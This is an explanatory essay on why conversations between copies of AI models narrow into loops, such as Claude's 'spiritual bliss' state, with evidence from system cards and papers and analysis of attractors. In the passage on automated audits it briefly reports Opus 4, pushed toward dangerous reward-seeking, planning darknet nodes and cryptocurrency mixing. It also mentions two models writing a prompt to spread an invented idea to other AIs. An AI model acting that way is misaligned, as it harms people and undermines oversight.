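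The 90–100% figure is the share of conversations that discussed consciousness and existence, usually early on, though people often quote it as the share that ended in bliss. The two are easy to confuse because Anthropic's description of the attractor covers both the talk of consciousness and the spiritual themes that followed. Anthropic gave no percentage for the later themes and wrote only "most". The percentage can't be worked out from the word counts either, because "consciousness" is as likely to come up in a sober discussion as in a blissful one.

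The ending may still have been very common. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview about Anthropic's experiments, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish describe it as the normal outcome. Fish, who set up the open-ended conversations, recalls that basically all of them ended that way.

Bowman's experience suggests that many different openings led to the bliss state. Bowman wrote prompts intended to produce strange conversations modelled on the "infinite backrooms", online dialogues between Claude instances that often mixed prophecy with the look of a computer terminal. Almost none turned out like that, and the bliss state kept appearing instead. Models given a topic would finish discussing it, thank each other and drift into bliss. Prompts that steered the conversation toward something else did prevent it.

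### When the models have a job to do

Anthropic also saw the bliss state in automated audits, where Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In one, the auditor tried to get the model to pursue rewards in dangerous ways. Opus 4 first made plans for darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing, but its later turns consisted of Japanese characters for concepts such as emptiness, short paradoxes about gates and paths, and a title of the Buddha.

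About 13% of these interactions entered the bliss state within 50 turns. If the chance of entering were the same at every turn, about 8% would have entered within 30 turns, by which point most of the open-ended conversations had reached spiritual themes. Having a task therefore seems to make the bliss state much rarer without ruling it out.

The same thing happened in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a Claude-based agent called Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a chief executive called Seymour Cash, an agent based on the same model, to put more pressure on Claudius to perform. The two agents discussed strategy in their own Slack channel. Staff sometimes woke up to find that the agents had been chatting all night and had moved on to "eternal transcendence".

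One of Cash's messages celebrated an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, with $527 in revenue and an infinite pipeline of further business. Although Cash had called the achievement final, Claudius replied with an "ultimate final confirmation" that repeated Cash's phrases and figures. The messages still included sales figures, but as part of the celebration.

Anthropic says it eventually solved the problem with "more aggressive prompting", but it doesn't give the wording or compare the agents with and without the new prompts. The upgrade from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 during the same phase may also have helped, since Anthropic's later tests found no bliss endings from the 4.5 generation onward. Still, Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because Bowman had also found that a steering prompt could keep conversations out of the bliss state.

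### Later Claude models end differently

In April 2026 Anthropic compared several generations of Claude in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. Each model talked to another instance of itself for 30 turns, starting from some variation on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model and reported these endings:

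| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss: affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols, celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to conclude | 55% |

The bliss ending did not appear in models from the 4.5 generation onward. An ending that never occurs in 200 conversations probably has a true rate below 1.5%, so this is a real change from Opus 4.1.

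The drop from "most" for Opus 4 to 32% for Opus 4.1 is harder to interpret. Anthropic's 2025 description of the bliss state included emoji exchanges and silence, while the 2026 comparison counts them as separate endings. The result also depends on when the harness stops, because the same conversation could count as bliss at turn 30 and as silence at turn 60. According to Bowman and Fish, long conversations calm down from a manic phase to near-emptiness, with many blank turns and then perhaps a single candle emoji.

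The emoji endings of the newer models differed from the earlier bliss endings in content as well as length. Opus 4.1 and its predecessors tended to use stars, galaxies and infinity signs, while Opus 4.6 used a waving hand, a thumbs-up and a small smile, as people do at the end of a text conversation.

Emoji use fell between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, then rose again with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, while Opus 4.5 averaged only 0.2, so at least four in five of its conversations contained none. Opus 4.6 ended more than half of its conversations in emoji exchanges.

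The topics also changed from model to model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those between instances of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself, and 46% of Opus 4.6's were about whether the exchange was a performance. Half of Mythos Preview's centred on uncertainty, usually about its own experience.

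These categories make the change look bigger than it was. In Anthropic's examples, an instance of Opus 4 opens by asking the other instance what kind of consciousness or experience it has, and an instance of Mythos Preview opens by asking what the other's experience is like right now. The questions are nearly the same, but Anthropic uses the first as an example of talk about consciousness and the second as an example of uncertainty.

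Mythos Preview's self-play conversations typically end in a way that resembles its behaviour with people. Anthropic's staff noticed that it tended to wrap up conversations earlier than they expected. In self-play, neither instance could stop, so they kept discussing their attempt to stop. Two instances wrote a sonnet together and then tried to end the conversation. One sent a handshake and promised not to answer if another symbol came. The other thanked it, sent a handshake back and agreed to let this be the last word, but the next turn was a turtle, an image from their sonnet.

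The tables of contents in Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 list no section on open-ended self-play. More recent results come from outside the company, and some seem to contradict Anthropic's earlier results.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reach the bliss state within the first half of a dialogue and stay there. The paper used a language model to place each dialogue in one of six phases, and it counts the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as bliss. A long exchange of single emoji could easily be classed as symbolic compression, so the disagreement with Anthropic may be mostly about the definition of bliss. The result still shows that other companies' models can end up in a similar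 state.

### Models from several companies

The climbing dialogue between copies of GPT-5.2 was part of a broader survey from February 2026. The researchers gave each model the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and let two copies talk for 30 turns, using five opening prompts such as "Let's have an open conversation. Explore freely." Five prompts are few compared with Anthropic's 200 conversations, but each model's conversations ended in roughly the same way across the prompts, and the differences between models were large.

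GPT-5.2 tended to build systems. In one conversation, two copies designed a "Growth Contract", a template for planning career projects, and revised it through a series of numbered versions. Each kept asking the other for a job to apply it to, although neither had one. Eventually one copy chose engineering and proposed several projects, including a better way for customers to recover their accounts.

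Another model turned big questions into governance frameworks and then refined the procedures indefinitely, with no philosophy. A third model started with concrete topics and ended in a farewell ceremony, repeating "Until then" and "The echo endures" for about 12 turns. The researchers described the conversations of xAI's Grok as word salad. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others, and Olmo, an open model, had no single characteristic ending.

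Ko and Geiping saw similar differences between models in self-play debates, where the models had a subject to discuss. In the examples they selected, copies of Nemotron grew more certain until they were repeating slogans, while copies of Gemini validated each other more and more. GPT-4.1 nano began using a fixed template to paraphrase the previous turn. A Claude Haiku model began to question the interaction itself as carefully as it had qualified its claims about the subject. Anthropic had also found Haiku 4.5 preoccupied with the conversation itself, which suggests that this habit doesn't depend on one particular opening prompt.

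The February researchers then asked one copy to play a user, expecting this to make the conversation more normal. The Grok copy playing a user asked for help with a spreadsheet, but several turns later the two copies were discussing fantasy football, a difficult video game and beer-related recipes, increasingly in capitals. The Claude copy playing a user said goodbye, exchanged hearts and hugs with the other copy, said goodbye again and finally described the laptop closing. The new roles gave the models more ordinary subjects, but the escalation and the long farewells remained.

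In another pairing, Claude Sonnet and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil", swore an oath to it and wrote a prompt intended to spread it to other AIs. Sonnet then pointed out that they were only repeating and amplifying their own outputs, and suggested it might be better to stop. Grok agreed, but the conversation still ended with both models sending the same two black squares with a wave between them.

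### Trying to forbid the pattern

Because GPT-5.2's habits were so consistent, the researchers forbade them with the same system prompt they used in the second climbing experiment. The nine bans in that prompt also covered protocols, code and discussions of how AI systems think. This time the opening prompt let the models discuss anything.

At first this worked. The two copies talked about being busy without feeling satisfied, and about why full days can seem so alike. But by turn 22, one copy was asking the other to pick one word from a list of worries and another from a list of types of work, so that it could prescribe a ten-minute task. The last turn was a procedure for writing a deliberately crude paragraph, including how to begin the first sentence, which hedging words to avoid, what to call the file and when to walk away.

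The copies avoided most of the forbidden vocabulary but still built a system. Banning a habit by listing its usual forms is difficult because the model can use a form that isn't on the list.

The same bans had worked better when the subject was climbing, although by the end the models were analysing a slip as a chain of failures, much as GPT-5.2 might debug software. Neither the bans nor the topic was enough alone, but together they kept the conversation going for 30 turns. It is not known what would have happened by turn 100.

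The need for a subject might also explain why prompting worked in Project Vend. Claudius and Cash had a shop to run, so a stronger prompt could direct them back to orders and customers, while two copies of GPT-5.2 with complete freedom had only each other's last message to return to.

### Where is the pattern stored?

Each of Anthropic's conversations started with a new transcript, so the pattern couldn't carry over from an earlier one. In the 2026 comparison, every model also had the same number of turns and the same type of opening prompt. The endings still differed between models, so the tendency toward a particular ending must come mainly from the weights. Connecting two chatbots may be enough to produce some kind of repetition, but it doesn't explain why one pair ends up with Sanskrit and another with a career plan.

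The same model can end up in different places depending on how the conversation is set up. *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026) compared conversations between two instances with monologues by a single instance. Opus 4.5 scored 5% for spiritual behaviour in the two-instance conversations and 98% in the monologues. The weights were the same in both cases, so Opus 4.5 had kept the tendency and the two-instance test mostly failed to bring it out.

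Korpman's 5% is higher than Anthropic's result of zero. If 5% of Opus 4.5's conversations had met Anthropic's definition of the bliss ending, the chance of seeing none in 200 would be about 1 in 29,000. So Korpman's measure of spiritual behaviour is presumably broader than Anthropic's.

In monologues, the score fell to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8. Other set-ups, including one that offered the model a menu of topics, could often raise it again. The weights are only one part of the rule $F$, so changing the harness or the system prompt can give the same model a different ending. A result of zero in one set-up shows that the ending is rare there, but it is weak evidence about other set-ups.

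The monologues also show that the pattern doesn't need a second model. In another of Anthropic's tests, a user sent Mythos Preview the word "hi" over and over. After about seven confused turns, the model would usually start a story or a newsletter and make it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. One story featured 11 animals on a quest against a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi". The user contributed almost nothing, so the escalation and collapse came from the model and its own earlier turns.

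It is much less clear which part of training puts these tendencies into the weights. Bowman and Fish say they are very uncertain about the cause. Claude models differ in their original training text, their later fine-tuning and the balance between parts of that fine-tuning, so comparing two generations can't isolate the change that mattered.

The details of a particular conversation depend on its transcript. Sonnet and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil" while talking, and the word persisted because it was in the transcript. If the harness had cleared the transcript, the next conversation would probably have been strange in a similar way, but it is unlikely to have involved the same colour.

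A transcript can affect a model's weights only if a developer trains the model on it or on a description of it. Bowman thinks descriptions of Claude behaving undesirably make such behaviour more likely in later models. Anthropic published its account of the bliss state in May 2025, and the transcripts attracted a lot of attention. But the ending disappeared from Anthropic's own test within a few generations and later became rare in Korpman's monologues. If the publicity did encourage it, other changes in training had a stronger effect.

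## Why do these conversations narrow and repeat?

A model's weights largely determine which ending its conversations drift toward, but that doesn't explain why the conversations narrow at all. Researchers and commentators have proposed several compatible causes, and most of the loops described so far probably had more than one.

### Repetition makes more repetition likely

Text already in the context becomes more probable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this on a model with 750 million parameters. They took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, gave the model 100 copies of each sentence in a row, and recorded the probability of every word. One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words. Further copies raised the probability more, until it levelled off. The effect occurred even with strings of random words, but it was stronger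 for sentences with a higher initial probability.

The model probably repeats itself because it learned a general tendency to copy from earlier in the text. Names and set phrases often recur within a document, so copying is usually a good way to predict what comes next. The model can't have learned to repeat itself by imitating people who do, since immediate repeats make up only about 0.02% of the sentences in its training text.

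Researchers have found a mechanism for this kind of copying in language models' *attention heads*, components that let a model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), copying takes two heads. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second, called an *induction head*, uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. Once a dialogue about climbing contains "Grades are local", an induction head that has just processed "Grades" will push the model toward "are". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this procedure doesn't depend on which words are involved. That would explain why random strings reinforce themselves too.

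A turn repeats exactly only if every token is the same. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token turn repeats exactly about 35% of the time. At 0.99 it repeats about 90% of the time, so a fairly small rise in the probabilities can turn an occasional repeat into a loop. Length matters even more, since at 0.9 per token a hundred-token turn would repeat exactly about once in 38,000 tries. The two copies of GPT-5.2 had shortened their advice about climbing grades to seven words by the time they got stuck repeating it.

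Models can also copy meaning without copying the exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or names as units of meaning, and that models use for tasks such as translation. When they disabled 32 of the ordinary token-copying heads in Llama 2 7B and asked it to copy a sentence, it wrote a paraphrase. A loop in which the wording changes but the message doesn't could therefore still come from copying. But Feucht and colleagues studied words and single sentences, so their results are weak evidence about a theme that lasts for 30 turns.

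Two models can lead each other into repetition without any instructions. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, which had been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Each conversation started with one sentence from a novel, news article or similar source and ran for 50 turns. In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models ended up repeating the same or similar text. One conversation started with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and finished as a list of errands: "I like to go to the local pharmacy", then the post office, the library and the bank.

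The set-up probably encouraged the repetition. Maiti and colleagues capped each turn at 50 tokens, which can cut it off mid-sentence. The list of errands broke off at "I like", and the obvious continuation is another errand. Each model also received only the other's last turn, so nothing from the start of the conversation could bring it back to train stations. Still, the models sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.7, so moderate randomness didn't prevent the loops. The other 15 conversations never settled into a loop, though some jumped to computer code or numerical data.

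Copying explains why a loop continues better than it explains why one starts. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave small models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always took the most probable next token. The text fell into repetition 82% of the time. In the model they examined most closely, two attention heads involved in copying became fully active only when the text already contained two identical sequences. The loop had begun by then, and the model had assigned high probabilities to the loop's tokens from the first cycle. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that another mechanism, spread over many heads, produces the first repeats, which then trigger the copying. Later parts of the network may strengthen the loop further. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that amplify the signal from induction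 heads.

It is also unclear how much of the tendency comes from the training text. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive text also wrote more repetitively. But models trained on the same text can differ. Vera Zúñiga started models from 96 random pairs of tokens, always took the most probable next token given the last two, and counted how often they got stuck on a single token. A small Pythia model got stuck from 43% of the starts, and a GPT-Neo model of similar size, trained on the same text, from 5%. The test is very narrow because it uses no prompt and a memory of only two tokens. With a memory of 16 tokens, four of six models never got stuck on a single token.

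### Small biases add up

Copying works on any phrase, so it can't explain why conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 kept reaching the same spiritual themes. The best-known explanation, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Alexander, 2025), starts from an experiment with images. When users asked ChatGPT to reproduce an image, then reproduce the result, and so on hundreds of times, the people in it gradually turned into grotesque racial caricatures, whatever the original showed. Alexander guesses that each reproduction contained a bias in the same direction, too small to notice in one image.

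Alexander supposes that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the character who best fits this description is "kind of a hippie". Such a character would have a slight tendency to bring up consciousness and bliss. The tendency would be undetectable in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it could build up over many turns when two copies of Claude talk to each other with no other subject.

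A small calculation shows how this could work. Let $x$ be how strongly the conversation leans toward a theme, and suppose that each speaker keeps 95% of the current lean and adds 0.05:

$$x(t+1) = 0.95\,x(t) + 0.05$$

The lean stops changing at $x = 0.05/(1-0.95) = 1$, twenty times the bias that each turn adds. Starting from zero, it reaches 0.30 after 7 turns and 0.79 after 30. If each speaker kept only half of the lean, it would settle at 0.1. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that the share each speaker keeps matters as much as the bias. A person who asks about a recipe and then about a tax form lowers that share with every message, which may be why ordinary users rarely see Claude end up in this state.

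Ko and Geiping have some evidence on whether leanings build up. In one version of their debates, two copies of a model discussed a controversial topic without assigned sides, and after each turn the model filled in a questionnaire about its position. Positions levelled off instead of becoming more and more extreme. The final value depended on the model, with Grok on the supportive side and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. This counts against a bias that grows without limit, but it is what the equation predicts. A position on a policy question may also behave differently from a mood or a favourite subject.

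In their interview about the bliss state, Bowman and Fish mostly accept the idea that small tendencies accumulate. Bowman says it "feels about right". Fish isn't surprised that two models reach some extreme, but is surprised that it is nearly always the same one. Fish suggests that, of Claude's many tendencies, the one that leads to the bliss state may be slightly stronger than the others.

That doesn't seem to be enough to explain why one theme dominates. In the equation, a theme that gains 0.05 per turn settles at 1 and a theme that gains 0.04 settles at 0.8, so a conversation should end up with plenty of both. For one theme to dominate, its growth has to suppress the others. Copying might do this, because once a theme is slightly ahead, more of its words are in the context, which makes the models more likely to use them again. A combination of per-turn gains and copying is plausible, but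 neither the equation nor Alexander's account includes it.

The interviewer Clara Collier raised another problem. If each model exaggerates what the other wrote, the conversation should get more and more manic, but it winds down into silence. Fish agreed that there seem to be distinct phases. The equation doesn't produce phases, because $x$ only climbs toward 1.

The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* lists other things that might increase from turn to turn: simplicity, certainty, talk about the conversation itself, and statements that are hard to contradict. "Everything is one" is simple, certain and hard to contradict. Rising simplicity would also lead to short turns and then blank ones, which answers Collier's objection. But it doesn't explain the Sanskrit, and copies of GPT-5.2 came to write very simple sentences without any mysticism.

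The same post considers whether models simply prefer bliss. A reply objects that this doesn't fit Anthropic's tests of Opus 4's preferences, in which the model chose between pairs of tasks and its favourites included writing a guide to building a cheap water filter. If preferences steered the conversations, at least some of them should have turned to useful projects like that.

### Two assistants and no user

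In self-play, both copies write as assistants, with no user to make requests, so the easiest thing to write is an offer of help. The easiest reply is thanks and another offer.

Asking one of the models to play the user helps less than you might expect. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained as assistants are poor at imitating users, and that better assistants are worse at it. When playing users, these models write tidy, cooperative messages and, according to earlier work cited in the paper, rarely end a conversation. Naous and colleagues therefore trained separate models on the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, including the point where the person left. The new models were better at stopping when a real user would have. They also performed better when training started from a base model rather than an assistant, so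 some of the difficulty seems to come from assistant training itself.

Models can also slip out of their assigned roles. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), an early system in which one model gave instructions and another carried them out, needed "Never flip roles!" in both prompts. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem in more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer agent and a seller agent. In one, the agent meant to book a hotel room began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Such slips occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of sale, and typically after seven or more turns. Telling the customer agent in its prompt that it wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue made them rarer but didn't eliminate them.

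Customer agents lost their role more often than sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data contain more examples of a business serving a customer than of a model acting as the customer, which fits the idea of a missing user. But they tested 22 customer models and only three sellers, so the comparison isn't balanced. Two Llama models had low rates of role loss, about 9% and 12%, so training a model as an assistant doesn't always have this effect.

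The most direct evidence comes from Olmo, whose developer has published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The researchers who recorded the climbing dialogue ran self-play on several checkpoints to test the theory that unusual conversations push a model back into the habits of a base model, including repeated patterns and gibberish.

In supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after the base model, developers train the model to imitate example replies. Early in this stage, the Olmo copies exchanged lists of what an assistant is for, then longer and longer chains of postscripts such as "No pressure!" Late in the stage, every conversation got stuck in a word-for-word 2-cycle. In one, both copies kept sending the same paragraph, which offered help with learning, creative ideas or a challenge and ended by asking what was on the other's mind.

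The next stage was preference training, which uses pairs of replies and pushes the model toward the better one. After this stage, the copies wrote a programming tutorial and a fantasy story whose plot moved forward. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Early in that stage, the copies discussed physics, gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid. Later, most conversations shrank to fragments such as "Just being. Together." with a drawing of a seedling.

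The loops from late in fine-tuning look more like two assistants with nobody to help than like a base model, since the repeated text was standard assistant language. But the preference-trained copies also had no user, and they found plenty to write about. The lack of a user may create a gap in the conversation, while later training affects what fills it. Maiti and colleagues also got loops from base models, so a pair can start repeating itself without any assistant training.

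Each checkpoint had only five conversations. All five ended in loops at the late fine-tuning checkpoint, which would happen about 3% of the time if the true rate were 50%, so loops were very probably common there. The frequency of the meditative ending is less certain, because it appeared in four of five conversations at one late checkpoint, which is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 99%.

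### The harness always asks for another turn

A model in an ordinary harness has to reply to every message, so in the terms used for email bots, the chance of a reply is exactly 1. Even after a goodbye, when a person could close the window, the model has to answer, usually with another goodbye.

Developers noticed these loops early. The CAMEL system gave its agents a marker for a finished task because without one they could keep thanking each other or saying goodbye indefinitely. *MARG* (2024), a system in which a group of agents reviews scientific papers, had the same problem. The leading agent would thank the others for their cooperation, they would reply "you're welcome", and it would thank them for their responses. These exchanges usually ended in identical messages, so the developers had the program check for duplicates and tell the agent not to send the message again.

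A conversation can loop without repeating its exact wording. Two copies of the finished Olmo model wished each other a calm harbour, gentle tides and stars to guide the way, then rearranged the images and sent them back. Silence also doesn't end the exchange, because the next turn is still due. After two copies of Claude had sent each other several blank turns, one wrote that exchanging silence was just the loop in its final form, and they said goodbye again.

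Having to reply also helps explain why conversations wind down. After a farewell, little is left to respond to, so turns get shorter, and short turns are much easier to repeat exactly. This would produce the late phase that Collier asked about, even if something else caused the earlier excitement.

The best test so far is Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4 conversations in which the instances could leave with ones in which they could not. Instances that could leave did so after about 7 turns, typically before any spiritual themes, emoji or silence appeared. They had expressed a lot of gratitude by then, and they brought the conversation to a natural close.

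So in most cases the bliss state appeared only after the instances would have stopped. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these conversations it ran. Being able to leave can't be the whole reason they ended, because Opus 4 didn't always leave when it could. In a separate test with 850 simulated users, it was much more likely to leave within the first 7 turns when users asked for harmful content than when they wanted help with code.

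The comparison doesn't show that the forced replies created the spiritual theme, because the exit may have ended the conversations before the theme had time to develop. A bias that builds up slowly would also be weak at turn 7. In the example above, the lean is 0.30 at turn 7 and 0.79 at turn 30. Mentioning an exit in the instructions could also change how a model writes from the first turn, by suggesting that the conversation should end at some point.

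### Telling the causes apart

Of these causes, only copying should directly produce identical turns, and it should do so with any phrase that starts to recur. Accumulated bias should produce a recurring theme, worded differently each time. Two assistants without a user should mainly exchange thanks and offers of help, whether or not the words repeat. If every message requires a reply, another message should follow every ending, probably a short one, but the requirement doesn't determine what that message will be about.

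Olmo would be a good model for an experiment, since anyone can choose a checkpoint and modify its internal parts. The late fine-tuning checkpoint loops reliably, so an experimenter could run a few hundred conversations under each of several conditions and change one thing at a time:

- **Disable the token-copying heads.** If copying sustains the loops, identical turns should give way to paraphrases of the same offer.
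- **Replace one copy with a model trained to play users.** If the missing user is the cause, the exchange of offers should stop, even though the harness still demands a reply to every turn.
- **Give both copies a way to end the conversation, but ignore it in half of the runs.** The instructions are then the same in every run. If bliss or endless farewells appear only where the harness ignored the request, the forced replies are responsible for them.

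Testing for accumulated bias requires a checkpoint with a theme, such as the meditative one from late in reinforcement learning. Every seven turns, the harness could replace the transcript with a neutral summary of the same length. If the bias is stored in the text, this would reset it to about zero each time, and with the numbers used above it would never exceed 0.30. The summary would also remove phrases that the model could copy, so the experimenter should repeat the test with the copying heads disabled. If the meditative fragments still appeared at the usual time, bias accumulated in the transcript couldn't be the cause.

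## Are the repeated patterns attractors in the strict sense?

Many different openings led Claude Opus 4 to the bliss state, which is a good reason to suspect an attractor. To meet the definition, the loop must also return to the pattern after a disturbance, and the pattern must continue beyond the point where the experimenters stopped. No experiment can fully establish that last condition, so it helps to work out first what is possible in principle.

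### What the update rule allows

If a conversation keeps every turn in context, its state can't cycle, because the context grows with each turn. Part of the state can repeat, such as the last few turns, but that part doesn't determine what comes next by itself. For example, two conversations could both have reached "Grades are local." while only one contains an unanswered question from 20 turns earlier that a model might still answer.

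No real context grows forever, though. GPT-4o-mini accepts 128,000 tokens, and beyond that the harness has to stop the conversation or drop some of the text. Suppose it keeps the last 12,000 characters and the model always picks the most probable token. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are about $100^{12{,}000} = 10^{24{,}000}$ possible contexts. Because this number is finite, a loop that runs long enough must eventually repeat a context. The same context always leads to the same next turn, so everything after that point repeats too. Every such loop therefore ends in a cycle or at a fixed point, which is a cycle of length one.

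The argument doesn't limit how long the cycle takes to appear. If the rule sent each context to another one chosen at random, the first repeat would typically come after roughly $10^{12{,}000}$ turns, the square root of the number of contexts. So the finite number of contexts doesn't explain why two chatbots start repeating themselves within 30 turns. The argument also doesn't show that every cycle is an attractor. If no context outside a cycle leads into it, a loop that started on the cycle would stay there forever, but changing one character could end the repetition for good.

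### Sampling makes loops metastable

The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so at ordinary temperatures a model in the climbing loop could write a turn about cooking, however unlikely that is. Enough such turns would push every line about climbing out of the context window. Given unlimited time, the conversation will leave any loop, so the pattern can be metastable but not permanent. In the very long run, even the opening stops mattering, because the conversation will have passed through every pattern many times.

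An exception can occur in the many programs that discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to a chosen total such as 0.9. If one token has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only one kept, so the program always draws it. A loop in which this is true of every token would repeat forever, even at a temperature above zero.

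For most purposes the important question is how long a pattern lasts. Suppose a repeated turn has ten tokens, each with a 99.9% chance of matching the previous copy. The whole turn then has about a 1% chance of differing. If any difference ended the pattern, it would survive 30 turns with probability $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$, so one unbroken 30-turn run barely distinguishes it from a permanent pattern. Ten unbroken runs are stronger evidence, because a pattern that broke at this rate would produce them only about 5% of the time. But 30-turn runs, however many, cannot detect a change that becomes likely only at turn 60, for example because the opening has by then dropped out of the context window.

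A conversation in a slow transient, meaning one that is still moving toward its resting point, could easily look settled because it changes so little from turn to turn. If it covers 1% of the remaining distance at each turn, it still has 74% of the original distance left after 30 turns.

A single unusual turn doesn't have to end a loop. If the next speaker goes back to the old wording, the pattern lasts much longer than the calculation suggests. Testing whether this happens requires disturbing loops on purpose, which a few researchers have done.

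### Paraphrases that alternate

The clearest cycles come from a loop with only one model. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to paraphrase a text, then to keep paraphrasing its own output, for 15 rounds in total. In one example, GPT-4o-mini started with a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. It called the filibuster a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8, and a "safeguard" again in round 9. The versions from rounds 7 and 9 were identical except for one added word.

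Wang and colleagues used a periodicity score to measure how closely the texts repeat every two rounds. They compared each text with the one from two rounds earlier and calculated the distance between them, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, scaled so that 0 means identical. The score is 1 minus the average distance, so a perfect 2-cycle scores 1. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86.

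The cycles are approximate. On average, texts two rounds apart still differed by 14% to 40%, partly because the average includes the early rounds. High similarity between texts two rounds apart doesn't establish a 2-cycle on its own, because a text that had stopped changing would also have a similarity score of 1. But the texts kept changing between rounds, and versions from even rounds resembled each other more than they resembled versions from odd rounds.

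The cycle probably has length two because the model must change the text, and the previous version is usually a good paraphrase of the current one. Wang and colleagues tested a variant in which each new text had to differ from both of the last two versions. The loop then settled into a 3-cycle, as this explanation predicts.

They also disturbed the loop by editing 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73. Random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62, though some of this drop occurs because the edits themselves make any two versions differ more. The alternation also persisted at a higher temperature, with random switching between four prompts, and with switching between four models. These results are good evidence that the cycle withstands small disturbances.

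However, the set-up had little randomness. In each round the model generated ten candidates and the program kept the most probable one, and as the loop settled, the candidates became nearly identical. When Wang and colleagues picked a candidate at random instead, the cycle weakened. Their main experiment is therefore close to the case without sampling, where theory guarantees a cycle of some length. The experiment also shows many attractors rather than one. Paraphrasing preserves meaning, so sentences about the filibuster and about soup can't end up in the same pair of versions.

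### Does the prompt decide?

Tacheny started with one sentence, about the power of music to connect people, and ran it through a small DeepSeek model 50 times with each of two prompts. The first prompt was to make the wording slightly more natural while keeping the meaning, and the second was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea.

Tacheny compared the results using embeddings. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. With the rewriting prompt, the similarity between consecutive versions stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, where 1 means identical. With the negating prompt, it mostly fluctuated between 0.2 and 0.6, and the texts never formed a stable group.

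Tacheny's experiment shows that the prompt affects whether a loop contracts or wanders, but it tested only one model, so it can't support Tacheny's conclusion that the prompt, and not the model, controls this. Kaplanski gave GPT-4o-mini an instruction to summarise and negate, similar to Tacheny's, and those loops settled into a narrow range of texts. Kaplanski's paraphrasing loops alternated as Wang and colleagues' did, while Tacheny saw no alternation. Tacheny's prompt asked for only slight changes, and paraphrases have nearly the same embedding, so an alternation in wording would have been hard to see.

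Tacheny's experiment used one starting sentence and no interruptions, so it can't test whether different starts converge or whether the loop returns after a disturbance. It does show how stopping too early can mislead. The experiment grouped similar texts at three settings for how tight a group had to be. At the middle setting, the rewriting loop spent steps 0 to 18 in one group and steps 21 to 50 in another, so an experimenter who stopped at step 18 would have mistaken the first group for the end. The same run had five groups at the strictest setting and one at the loosest.

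### Do debates end in separate regions?

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in conversations between two models. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty, and converted each response into an embedding of 384 numbers. They subtracted each topic's average embedding to remove the subject matter. In self-play, this gave each model a cloud of points, with one endpoint per topic, and they asked whether the clouds of different models were separate.

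Let $s_{A,i}$ be the endpoints of model $A$, $n_A$ their number and $\mu_A$ their average. The spread of the cloud is

$$W(A) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i \lVert s_{A,i} - \mu_A \rVert^2$$

The separation score compares this with the nearest other model:

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

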